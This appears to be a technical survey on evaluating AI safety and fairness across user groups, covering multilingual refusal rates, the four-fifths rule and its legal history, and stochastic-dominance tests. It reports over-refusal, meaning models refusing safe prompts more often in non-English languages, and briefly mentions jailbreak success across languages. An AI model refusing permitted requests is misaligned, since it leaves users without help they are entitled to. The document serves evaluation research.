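Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, tested two open models in English and 11 other languages. Their sources included XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

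The two models failed in different ways. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English but only 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts at a similar rate in most languages, but its over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

A pooled score would hide much of this difference. In Turkish, Llama handled about 80% of the XSTest prompts correctly and Qwen about 78%. But Llama answered roughly 61 unsafe prompts and refused 27 safe ones, while Qwen answered 50 unsafe prompts and refused 52 safe ones.

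The effect of language also depends on the type of request. On a set of jailbreak prompts, both models refused more often in Bengali than in English. Llama's refusal rate rose from 28.9% to 56.7% and Qwen's from 18.9% to 60.0%. Jailbreaks written for English may work less well when translated. Bengali speakers could therefore appear better protected than English speakers in a test with many jailbreaks, but less protected in a test with plain harmful requests.

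Other studies have also broadly found that safety is weaker outside English, though the gap varies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human ratings, found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the gap depended on the type of harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately. It found that in languages with little training data, models often answered harmful requests as well as harmless ones. The models' internal activity still differed between the two types, so the failures don't seem to come simply from not understanding the request.

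Translation can change a prompt's meaning. Al Sahili and colleagues checked for this with a judge model. Of the prompts it classed as harmful in English, it classed 6.7% as benign after translation. Some of these changes were probably the judge's mistakes, since it matched the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. No bilingual reviewers have confirmed the translations, so the smaller differences between languages may not be real.

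### Reporting the worst group

A small group has little effect on a pooled rate, however badly a model treats it. One remedy is to publish the highest error rate for any group next to the average, because that rate doesn't depend on the group's size.

Evaluators can also report results separately for each type of harm. Contreras tested 20 models in May and June 2025, and none passed more than 45.5% of the prompts on privacy and impersonation, including Claude Haiku 3.5, which had the best overall average. Contreras suggests that developers may see some impersonation of public figures as satire, so part of this weakness could be a disagreement about the rules.

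Ranking the models by their worst area changes the order considerably. Grok 3 and Mistral Large 2 had similar averages, 68.7% and 69.7%, but their lowest area scores were 40.9% and 13.6%. Grok 3 ranked thirteenth by average but joint second by worst area.

These positions depend on few prompts. After Contreras discarded prompts that the judge had scored inconsistently, each area had 20 to 25 left. Grok 3's lowest score was 9 passes out of 22, while the models ranked second to sixth by average each had 7 out of 22. If Grok 3 had failed two more prompts in that area, it would have tied with them.

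Contreras found no statistically significant difference between any two models' averages, but the test was weaker than necessary because it treated the large differences between areas as random noise. Every model answered the same prompts, so comparing two models prompt by prompt would have removed most of that noise.

### Groups that intersect

Separate results for each characteristic can still miss a problem that affects people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose a model's over-refusal rate depends on a user's education and first language, and the four combinations are equally common.

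| Over-refusal rate | Native speaker | Non-native speaker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More education | 7% | 1% | 4% |
| Less education | 1% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | 4% | 4% | 4% |

An evaluator who checked education and language separately would find no difference, even though the model refuses two of the four combinations seven times as often as the other two. Real effects are unlikely to cancel out so exactly. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, the two disadvantages reinforced each other, and the models did worst with non-native speakers who had less education. Separate tables for education and language would show both effects but understate how badly the models served people with both disadvantages.

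*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) directly compared intersecting groups with their component groups. It measured how often models refused harmful prompts aimed at each group, such as requests for insults. A low refusal rate here is bad for the group because the model more often complies with requests to attack it, but a low rate on harmless requests from members of the group would be good for them.

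### The objection that finer groups are too small

Measuring a separate refusal rate for each request type and user group can take more data than an evaluator has. Measuring an over-refusal rate of 2% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 750 answers. Doing that for each of the 2,700 biographies in the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues would take about two million answers for a single type of request. With so many groups, some would also have high measured rates by chance.

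When refusals are rare, splitting them into even a few groups can leave very few in each. *HealMed* (2026) asked models medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. If each language had the same number of questions, 14 of the 16 refusals were in those two languages. This is good evidence that refusals were concentrated there, but a difference of two refusals is too small to show that the rate was higher in Zulu than in Swahili. The 95% confidence interval for Zulu alone runs from about 1% to 4%.

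When every biography combines several characteristics, each answer provides evidence about all of them, so an evaluator can estimate the average effect of education or race without a large sample for every combination. Sending the same prompts to each group also reduces the amount of data needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts then cancel out. Neither method helps much in detecting an effect that appears only in one rare combination.

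Statistical models can stabilise the estimates for small groups by pulling them towards the overall average. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes a group that the evaluated model treats badly look closer to average, and the pull is strongest for the smallest groups. It is better to choose in advance the few combinations of request type and user group where there is a specific reason to expect harm, and to collect enough answers for each.

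## The four-fifths rule and ratios taken at one threshold

An evaluator who has separate rates for two groups must then decide how large a gap should cause concern. The best-known standard is the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a gap as a warning sign if one group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Many developers of AI systems have adopted the 80% figure as a general test of fairness. But the rule compares rates at a single cutoff, and it can miss very large differences in failure rates when systems rarely fail.

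### Origin in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination, but it left unclear whether employers could keep using tests that some groups passed less often than others. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break the law without intending to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.

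Several federal agencies enforced employment discrimination law, and each had its own guidance on tests. In 1978 four of them, including the Justice Department and the main enforcer, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), jointly issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* why a simple ratio mattered so much. The agencies required an employer to validate a test, which meant a complex and costly study of whether it was related to the job, only if the test had an adverse impact on a group.

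The agencies identified adverse impact mainly by the impact ratio. If *s*<sub>*g*</sub> is the share of group *g* that gets the favourable outcome, the group's impact ratio is

$$\mathrm{IR}_g=\frac{s_g}{\max_h s_h}$$

where the denominator is the highest rate for any group. If an employer selects 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.67/0.90 = 0.74. The agencies would generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, because it is below 0.8.

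They presented the ratio as a rule of thumb for setting enforcement priorities, not for resolving individual complaints. They also recognized that a ratio above 0.8 could still indicate adverse impact if the difference was statistically and practically significant, and that a ratio below 0.8 might not if the numbers were small. An employer who encourages many more people from a disadvantaged group to apply may also lower that group's selection rate without treating anyone worse.

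Courts have generally not adopted the rule as their test for disparate impact. The impact ratio bears only on the first of a case's three steps, where the claimant has to show, usually with statistics, that a practice excludes a protected group disproportionately. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to show this, and courts usually give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If the defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

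### Legal standing in December 2026

The Guidelines lost much of their official support on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department told the EEOC that they are unconstitutional, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). (Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.) The opinion's main argument is that employers who can be liable for unequal results alone will make race-based decisions to avoid liability. Under its reading of Title VII, disparate impact is only a way of detecting practices that probably involve intentional discrimination. A claimant would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. The employer would need to show only that the practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose.

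The opinion criticises the Guidelines mainly for their approach to validation, including the 34 items of documentation listed as essential for one kind of study, and doesn't mention the four-fifths ratio. But the ratio mattered to employers mainly because a low ratio triggered validation, so removing that requirement would remove most of the ratio's practical effect. The Justice Department announced that businesses could use tools such as aptitude tests and criminal background checks without fear that a difference in outcomes between groups would by itself violate Title VII.

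The opinion did not repeal the Guidelines, which it describes as "still in effect today". It also lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), so employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that state-law claims survive.

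In July the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued an interim rule that removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring regulations. Federal agencies must still use selection methods that are job-related and professionally developed. The rule took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.

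The EEOC has moved to rescind the Guidelines themselves. According to Constangy's *The Big Ten*, the agency's regulatory agenda includes a final rule to rescind them and a proposed rule to end related record-keeping. The National Law Review cautioned that an agenda lists an agency's plans and doesn't change existing law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review.

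The constitutional dispute dates back at least to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about a firefighter promotion exam, in which the Supreme Court declined to decide whether fear of a disparate-impact claim could ever justify treating people differently by race. Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the Justice Department's arguments in future challenges.

The ratio's mathematical weaknesses are the same whatever happens to the Guidelines. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software and many fairness tools outside employment use similar ratios.

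### Small samples and selective employers

Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hired 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, so both have an impact ratio of 0.67. Firm 1 hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, while Firm 2 hired 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If Firm 2 had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would still be 0.67, but men would be the disadvantaged group.

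The evidence against Firm 1 is stronger but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the firm treated both groups alike, a gap of 10 percentage points or more would occur by chance about 10% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, such a gap would occur by chance less than one time in a million.

Small employers would therefore often fail the rule if the agencies applied it rigidly. Suppose a firm has ten applicants from each of two groups, and everyone has the same 25% chance of being hired. One group's hiring rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 78% of the time. Even with 100 applicants from each group, this will happen more than a third of the time.

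A ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, one employer hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, while a second hires 90% and 73%.

| | Selective employer | Less selective employer |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants hired | 2% | 90% |
| Black applicants hired | 1.5% | 73% |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 (fails) | 0.81 (passes) |
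| Difference in percentage points | 0.5 | 17 |
| Fewer Black applicants hired, per 1,000 from each group | 5 | 170 |
| Lower rejection rate divided by higher | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The first employer fails the rule and the second passes, although the second employer's practice deprives 34 times as many Black applicants of a job. The ratio of rejection rates, in the last row, gives the opposite result, with almost no gap at the first employer and a very large one at the second.

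Replacing the ratio with a significance test solves the problem of small samples, but with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The result also still depends on selectivity, because a difference of the same size is easier to detect when rates are near 0% or 100%. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 55% takes about ten times as much data as distinguishing 0.1% from 5.1%. Raghavan and Kim therefore favour considering both the size of a gap and the strength of the evidence for it, as courts do.

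### How a screening rule became a definition of fairness

Computer scientists turned the rule into something its creators had not intended. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, distinguish three meanings of "disparate impact". It can mean a body of law, a court's finding that someone has broken that law, or a number that software calculates. In a common computer-science definition, a dataset "has disparate impact" if

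$$\frac{\Pr(\text{favourable outcome}\mid\text{minority})}{\Pr(\text{favourable outcome}\mid\text{majority})}\le 0.8$$

This definition leaves out most of the legal process, including the employer's defence, the search for alternatives, and the choice of whom to compare. To decide whether women are underrepresented among firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, a court might need to choose between the population of Brooklyn and that of all New York City. The choice depends on the facts of the case and the law that applies, while software uses whoever is in the dataset.

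The software definition also compares a single minority category with the majority, whereas the 1978 rule compares each group with the group that has the highest rate. Suppose an employer hires 60% of applicants from the majority, 80% from minority A and 50% from minority B, and the two minorities have the same number of applicants. Under the 1978 rule, minority B has an impact ratio of 0.50/0.80 = 0.63, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The software definition merges the two minorities, whose combined rate is 65%, and gives a ratio of 0.65/0.60 = 1.08, which hides minority B's low rate.

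Watkins and colleagues also stress that someone has to decide which outcome counts as favourable. Swapping "yes" and "no" gives a different ratio, as it did for the two employers above. The choice seems obvious in hiring, because applicants want the job, but it is less obvious for a model's refusals, which can be correct or mistaken.

### Passing the test without fixing the problem

The agencies used the ratio to examine decisions employers had already made, but many developers use it earlier, to shape the model. Raghavan and Kim describe the usual goal as finding the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8. Firms often test a model, remove the data that contribute most to the gap between groups, and repeat until the model passes.

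A model can pass the four-fifths rule and still perform badly. One that chooses applicants at random selects from every group at the same rate on average but can't identify the best candidates. A chatbot that gives unsafe answers to half of the requests from every group has a perfect impact ratio of 1.

Developers can also change the ratio by choosing different test data. Suppose a model selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of 100 from another, a ratio of 0.75. The developer adds 20 highly qualified applicants from the second group to the test, and the model selects them all. It now selects 65 of 120 from that group, or 54%, and the ratio rises to 0.90. The model hasn't changed, and real applicants from the second group are no better off. A safety evaluator could get the same effect by adding easy prompts in a language where the model does badly.

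Even an honest developer has to guess who will apply. A model that passes with applicants in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. If a tool searches a website for the ten best candidates, it isn't clear whether the applicants are everyone on the site or only people with suitable qualifications. This is the hiring version of the request-mix problem in the previous section.

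Raghavan and Kim worry that pressure to satisfy the ratio will lead developers to do so without fixing the underlying unfairness. The Office of Legal Counsel worries that the same pressure will lead employers to consider race in order to change their results.

### The case for a quick first screen

The rule is still useful for deciding where to look first. Anyone can apply it using four counts, without access to the model or knowledge of statistics. Agencies with limited staff can use it to screen many employers and investigate the largest gaps. The original Guidelines used it in roughly this way, with exceptions for cases where it works badly.

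Another advantage of comparing selection rates, which significance tests share, is that it requires no information about who deserved to be selected. That information is often missing, because an employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, and it can also be biased. If a firm's managers gave unfairly low performance reviews to one group, a model could predict those reviews accurately and seem fair by any measure that relies on them, but the group's low selection rate would still be visible.

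Raghavan and Kim add that the pressure to pass can do some good. Several models may be about equally accurate but have very different gaps between groups, and a developer has little reason to look for the one with the smallest gap unless somebody checks.

They recommend keeping such comparisons, but also having developers report, before a model goes into use, how accurate it is overall, whether it is less accurate for some groups, and whether people from different groups who get the same score go on to do equally well. Passing these checks shouldn't protect a firm from later challenges, since that protection would increase the incentive to manipulate the tests.

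The four-fifths rule can be applied without knowing the right answer, but this advantage is much smaller in safety evaluations. An evaluator can judge every answer a model gives and so measure each group's error rate directly, though some judgements may be wrong. In hiring, no one sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

### Why the ratio misses rare failures

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 99% of requests from one group and 92% from another. The impact ratio is 0.92/0.99 = 0.93, well above 0.8. But the failure rates are 1% and 8%, so people in the second group get unacceptable answers eight times as often. If each group sends a million requests, the second group gets 70,000 more unacceptable answers than the first.

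The better a model performs for its best-served group, the more inequality the rule allows. If that group has a failure rate of *f*, another group passes as long as its own failure rate is at most

$$1-0.8(1-f)=0.2+0.8f$$

| Failure rate, best-served group | Highest failure rate that passes | How many times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 28% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 20.8% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 201 |

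A model always passes the rule if every group gets acceptable answers at least 80% of the time. This makes the rule nearly useless for most safety tests of leading models. A model could fail one user in a thousand in one language and one in five in another and still pass.

In the study by Al Sahili and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rates for unsafe prompts come close to this limit. Bengali has an impact ratio of 0.83 relative to English, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the model failed to refuse almost eight times as often in Bengali. Turkish, with a ratio of 0.71, would fail the rule.

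A ratio of failure rates would reveal these differences, but it can exaggerate tiny ones. If a model fails once in 100,000 answers for one group and twice in 100,000 for another, the ratio is two, but the difference is only one failure per 100,000 answers. If the first group has no observed failures, the ratio is undefined. The simplest solution is to publish each group's failure rate and number of answers, so that readers can work out both the ratio and the difference.

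### Local Law 144 and the choice of cutoff

The impact ratio needs a yes-or-no outcome, but many hiring tools give each candidate a score. In November 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. The city then had to decide how auditors should calculate a ratio from scores.

The first draft of the rules would have had auditors divide each group's mean score by the highest group's mean. A revised draft would have had them find the median score of all candidates, calculate the share of each group that reached it, and divide each share by the highest one. The law requires auditors to report these ratios but doesn't set a minimum for them.

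A ratio of means is flawed because it depends on where the scale starts. If two groups have means of 40 and 50, the ratio is 0.8. Adding 50 points to every score raises the ratio to 90/100 = 0.9, even though the ranking of candidates and the gap between the groups stay the same. The median version avoids this problem because the median rises with the scores, but it measures the gap only at the point where half of the candidates pass.

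While the rules were still a draft, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that neither version could reliably detect bias. In their first example, two groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 50. The standard deviations are 10 − *δ* for group a and 10 + *δ* for group b, or 6 and 14 when *δ* = 4. The groups have the same mean and median, so both versions of the rule give a ratio of 1 however far apart the standard deviations are.

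The table shows what happens at other cutoffs. Higher scores are better here, unlike the harm scores in earlier sections.

| Cutoff | Group a passes | Group b passes | Impact ratio | Group a fails | Group b fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.96% | 92.3% | 0.92 | 0.04% | 7.7% |
| 40 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 0.80 | 4.8% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 0.20 | 95.2% | 76.2% |
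| 70 | 0.04% | 7.7% | 0.006 | 99.96% | 92.3% |

An employer who picks only top candidates, with a cutoff of 70, would choose almost nobody from group a. The ratio of selection rates at that cutoff is below 0.01, although an auditor using the median as the cutoff would have found equal rates.

At a cutoff of 30, group b is worse off, but the impact ratio is 0.92, which easily passes the four-fifths rule and hides most of the problem. If the scores measured the quality of a chatbot's answers and anything below 30 was dangerous, group b would get dangerous answers about 180 times as often as group a. The gaps at 30 and 70 are symmetric, so the ratio of failure rates at 30 is 0.006, the same as the ratio of pass rates at 70. The gap at 70 fails the rule and the gap at 30 passes only because the rule compares pass rates.

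### Impact ratios at every cutoff

Filippi and colleagues suggest calculating the impact ratio at every possible cutoff and plotting the results as a curve. Let *S* be a candidate's score and *Q*(*p*) the score below which a share *p* of all candidates falls. If the employer rejects that share, group *g*'s impact ratio is

$$\mathrm{IR}_g(p)=\frac{\Pr(S\ge Q(p)\mid g)}{\max_h\Pr(S\ge Q(p)\mid h)}$$

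The median rule is the single point *p* = 0.5 on this curve. If all groups have identical score distributions, the curve stays at 1 until the employer rejects everyone. Equality at every cutoff is a much stronger requirement than equality at one. A group stochastically dominates another if it does at least as well at every cutoff. Neither group dominates in the first example, because group a does better below 50 and group b above it.

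In another of their examples, the groups differ only among high scorers. Half of each group has scores centred on 30, and the other half has scores centred on 70 in group a and 80 in group b. The ratio of means is 0.91, and the ratio at the median is close to 1. But if the high scorers in both groups have a standard deviation of 4 and the employer sets a cutoff of 75, about 5% of group a and 45% of group b would pass, a ratio of 0.12.

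The researchers propose two ways to summarise a curve. The first, AucDI, is the average impact ratio over all cutoffs. The second, PfDI, is the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8:

$$\mathrm{AucDI}_g=\int_0^1\mathrm{IR}_g(p)\,\pi(p)\,dp,\qquad \mathrm{PfDI}_g=\int_0^1\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{IR}_g(p)\ge0.8\}\,\pi(p)\,dp$$

The weight *π*(*p*) reflects how likely the employer is to reject a share *p* of the candidates. Filippi and colleagues gave every share the same weight and treated a value below 0.8 on either measure as a sign of bias, though they note that other limits are possible.

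If the two groups in the first example are the same size, AucDI is about 0.74 for group a and 0.93 for group b, while PfDI is about 0.61 and 0.87. Both measures detect the bias against group a that the mean and median miss. But neither flags group b, even though its members fall below 30 much more often.

This happens because both summaries still count passes. The impact ratio for group b drops below 0.8 only at cutoffs between about 40 and 45, and never falls below 0.78. Giving more weight to low cutoffs wouldn't help, because every curve starts at 1, where nobody is rejected. In a safety test where failures are rare, the part of the distribution that matters is at these low cutoffs, where the impact ratio has to be close to 1 even if one group fails much more often than the other. Plotting each group's failure rate at every threshold avoids this problem.

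### Results from 77,460 job candidates

Filippi and colleagues also analysed data on 77,460 people from a recruitment company that had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100. The company passed candidates who scored at least 50. The researchers compared them by gender and by five ethnic categories, which gave 20 combinations of model and characteristic.

In 16 of the 20, the median rule and the company's actual cutoff put the same groups below 0.8. The results differed in the other four, all of which concerned ethnicity. The table shows which group caused each difference.

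| Model | Group | Ratio of means | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the actual cutoff | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.86 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.93 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.89 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.90 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The median rule failed to flag a ratio below 0.8 in three cases and wrongly flagged one other. The ratio of means also failed to flag those three. For model 1, the disagreement is mostly due to the sharp limit, since 0.800 and 0.786 are almost the same. The differences for the other three models are around 0.1, which is large enough to matter even without a fixed limit.

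The proposed measures did not clearly solve the problem. Across all five ethnic groups in these four cases, four results were below 0.8 at the company's actual cutoff. AucDI flagged two of the four. PfDI flagged all four but also flagged three results above 0.8, including a ratio of 0.97 for white candidates. These cases are a poor guide to typical accuracy because the researchers selected them for disagreement between the median and the actual cutoff.

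Filippi and colleagues recommend using the real cutoff if the auditor knows it, and looking at several measures otherwise. PfDI's extra warnings could still be useful if the company later changed its cutoff. Safety evaluators usually don't have a known cutoff, because there is rarely one agreed score at which an answer becomes harmful.

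## Stochastic dominance: comparing whole distributions of harm

Evaluators who can't agree on the score at which an answer becomes harmful can compare two models' failure rates at every threshold. If model A has the lower rate at all of them, the choice of threshold can't change which model does better. Economists call this relation stochastic dominance and have long used it to compare incomes and investments. It compares failure rates directly, so it avoids the weakness of impact-ratio curves, which stay close to 1 where failures are rare.

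### First-order dominance

Write *Z*<sub>*A*</sub> for the harm score of a randomly chosen case from model A, and *R*<sub>*A*</sub>(*t*) = Pr(*Z*<sub>*A*</sub> ≥ *t*) for A's failure rate at threshold *t*. Model A dominates model B at first order if

$$R_A(t)\le R_B(t)\ \text{ for every } t,\quad\text{and}\quad R_A(t)<R_B(t)\ \text{ for some } t$$

In a plot of failure rate against threshold, A's curve never rises above B's. Equivalently, each quantile of A is no higher than the same quantile of B. Economists usually reverse the inequality because they compare incomes, where more is better.

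First-order dominance settles the comparison for everyone who thinks that more harm is worse, however they weigh mild harm against severe harm. Let *ℓ*(*z*) be the loss that someone assigns to a score of *z*. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to *T*, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z)]=\ell(0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell(t)-\ell(t-1)\big]\,R(t)$$

No bracket is negative if the loss never falls as harm rises, so lower failure rates at every threshold can't lead to a higher expected loss. But if A's failure rate is higher at even one threshold, someone who cares only about that threshold will prefer B.

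In Example 2, model A scores 1 on 10% of cases and model B scores 4 on 2.5%. A's curve stays at 10% up to a threshold of 1 and then drops to zero, while B's stays at 2.5% up to a threshold of 4. The curves cross, so neither model dominates at first order.

### Second-order dominance

Many people would add that severe harm is more than proportionally bad, so that one case with a score of 4 is worse than four cases with a score of 1. For them, the relevant quantity is the expected excess harm above each threshold:

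$$H_A(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_A-t,\,0)\big]=\int_t^\infty R_A(s)\,ds$$

*H*<sub>*A*</sub>(*t*) is the area under model A's failure-rate curve to the right of *t*. Model A dominates model B at second order if *H*<sub>*A*</sub>(*t*) is never larger than *H*<sub>*B*</sub>(*t*) and is smaller for some *t*.

| Threshold | Failure rate, A | Failure rate, B | Excess harm, A | Excess harm, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
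| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.0875 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.5% | 0 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0% | 2.5% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0% | 2.5% | 0 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |

A's excess harm is never larger than B's, so A dominates at second order. To see whose preferences this respects, write the expected loss in terms of *H*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z)]=\ell(0)+\ell'(0)\,H(0)+\int_0^\infty \ell''(t)\,H(t)\,dt$$

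If the loss rises with harm, and rises at least as fast at higher scores, then *ℓ*′ and *ℓ*″ are zero or positive, and nobody with such a loss function can prefer B. Second-order dominance also means that A's CVaR is no higher than B's for any tail size, which fits the earlier results for this example.

Second-order dominance has two limitations that matter in safety testing. Since *H*(0) is the mean, a model cannot dominate one with a lower mean. If A's mild failures rose from 10% of cases to 11%, A would no longer dominate B, even though only B would have severe failures. Like CVaR, second-order dominance also depends on the distances between scores, whereas first-order dominance depends only on their order. If B's severe failures scored 1.5 instead of 4, neither model would dominate.

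### What an undecided comparison shows

When neither model dominates at first order, the ranking depends on how much worse severe harm is than mild harm. In Example 2, A is better if a severe failure is more than four times as bad as a mild one, and B is better if it is less than that.

A company that expects the same bad publicity from any unsafe answer should therefore choose B. If a score of 1 is a vague hint about a toxin and a score of 4 is a working recipe, a biosecurity agency should choose A.

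### Testing for dominance with samples

An evaluator sees only a sample of each model's answers, so the observed curves may cross by chance when the true curves don't. Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, developed tests for dominance of any order. They resemble the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two distribution functions. The starting assumption is that A is at least as safe as B at every threshold, and the test statistic measures the largest violation:

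$$T=\sqrt{\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}}\;\max_t\big[\hat R_A(t)-\hat R_B(t)\big]$$

Here *n*<sub>*A*</sub> and *n*<sub>*B*</sub> are the numbers of answers, and the hats mark observed failure rates. The evaluator rejects the assumption if *T* is larger than chance would plausibly produce. A bootstrap can estimate how large that is:

1. Pool the scores from both models.
2. Draw two new samples of the original sizes from the pool, with replacement, and calculate *T* for them.
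3. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Reject the assumption at the 5% level if the real *T* exceeds 95% of the simulated values.

Pooling simulates two models with identical distributions, which is the case most likely to produce a false rejection. First-order tests with continuous scores don't need simulation because their 5% critical value in large samples is always about 1.22. Second-order tests have no such universal value, and Barrett and Donald proposed several methods for them that use simulation or the bootstrap. Schaub's *Estimating Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, a package for the statistics language R, implements their first- and second-order tests.

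Harm scores are usually discrete, which makes the standard critical value much too strict. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 answers from each model in Example 2 and finds 100 mild failures from A and 25 severe ones from B. With the standard value, rejecting the assumption that B is at least as safe as A requires a violation of 5.5 percentage points. The largest violation is only 2.5 points, so the test would not reject the assumption, even though B gave 25 severe answers and A gave none. The bootstrap accounts for most scores being tied at zero, which lowers the requirement to about 1.8 points, so it does reject the assumption. Both methods reject the opposite assumption, that A is at least as safe as B, because the violation there is 7.5 points.

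Models usually answer the same prompts, so their scores aren't independent. *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes* (Linton, Maasoumi and Whang, 2003) allows for this by calculating the statistic on many smaller subsets of the data. Each subset has to keep the models' answers to the same prompt together. The largest violation also comes from a single threshold, which may be a weakness. *Empirical Likelihood Tests for Pairwise Stochastic Dominance* (Arvanitis, McGee and Post, 2026) instead combines the evidence from several places where the two curves come close to touching.

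### Assuming dominance or having to prove it

If Barrett and Donald's test doesn't reject dominance, the evaluator can't conclude that A dominates B, because the sample may be too small to reveal a violation. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) therefore starts from the opposite assumption, that A does not dominate B, and looks for enough evidence to reject it.

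For example, a developer tests an updated model and its predecessor on 1,000 prompts each.

| Failures | Updated model | Old model | *t* statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild or worse | 40 | 80 | 3.8 |
| Severe | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |

The updated model did better at both thresholds, so a test with dominance as its null hypothesis can't reject it. But the evidence doesn't establish dominance either. That would require a significant difference at every threshold, so the smallest *t* statistic would have to exceed about 1.64. The difference in severe failures is far too small for that. If the old model had given 16 severe answers instead of 6, the smallest statistic would have been 2.7 and the developer could have claimed dominance.

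The starting assumption matters most when data are scarce. If regulators assumed that every update was at least as safe as the previous model, a developer could pass by running a very small test. If developers instead had to reject the assumption that the update was less safe, they would have a reason to collect more answers.

Proving dominance over the whole range is impossible when scores are continuous in the tail. Suppose the worst answer in the test came from model B. At that score, B has one failure and A has none, so the *t* statistic is about 1 whatever the sample size, which is below the critical value of 1.64. In general, if A has no failures at a threshold and B has a small number *k*, the statistic is about √*k*. It passes 1.64 when *k* is 3, although an exact test with equal sample sizes requires five failures.

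Davidson and Duclos recommend claiming dominance only over a restricted range, such as all thresholds up to a score of 3. The data can also determine the range, which then widens as the sample grows, much as a confidence interval narrows. In their simulations, bootstrap versions of their tests could be much more reliable than versions using standard large-sample critical values.

They also defend the restriction on ethical grounds. In studies of poverty, it can be reasonable to treat everyone below a survival income as equally deprived. An evaluator of AI models could similarly merge all scores above a certain level, provided the merged category contains enough failures to test. This makes sense if the category means "a complete, working recipe", because further detail adds little, but much less sense if it ranges from one injury to thousands of deaths.

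### Almost stochastic dominance

Exact dominance can fail because of a trivial violation. Suppose one model's harm score is always 1, and another's is 0 except once in a million cases, when it is 2. Neither model dominates the other at first order, though almost everyone would choose the second. Almost stochastic dominance allows such small violations. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (Müller and Wiesel, 2026) traces the concept to a 2002 paper by Leshno and Levy.

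To measure the violation, compare the models' quantiles. Let *V* be the total of the gaps where A is worse and *W* the total where A is better:

$$V=\int_0^1\big(Q_A(u)-Q_B(u)\big)_+\,du,\qquad W=\int_0^1\big(Q_B(u)-Q_A(u)\big)_+\,du$$

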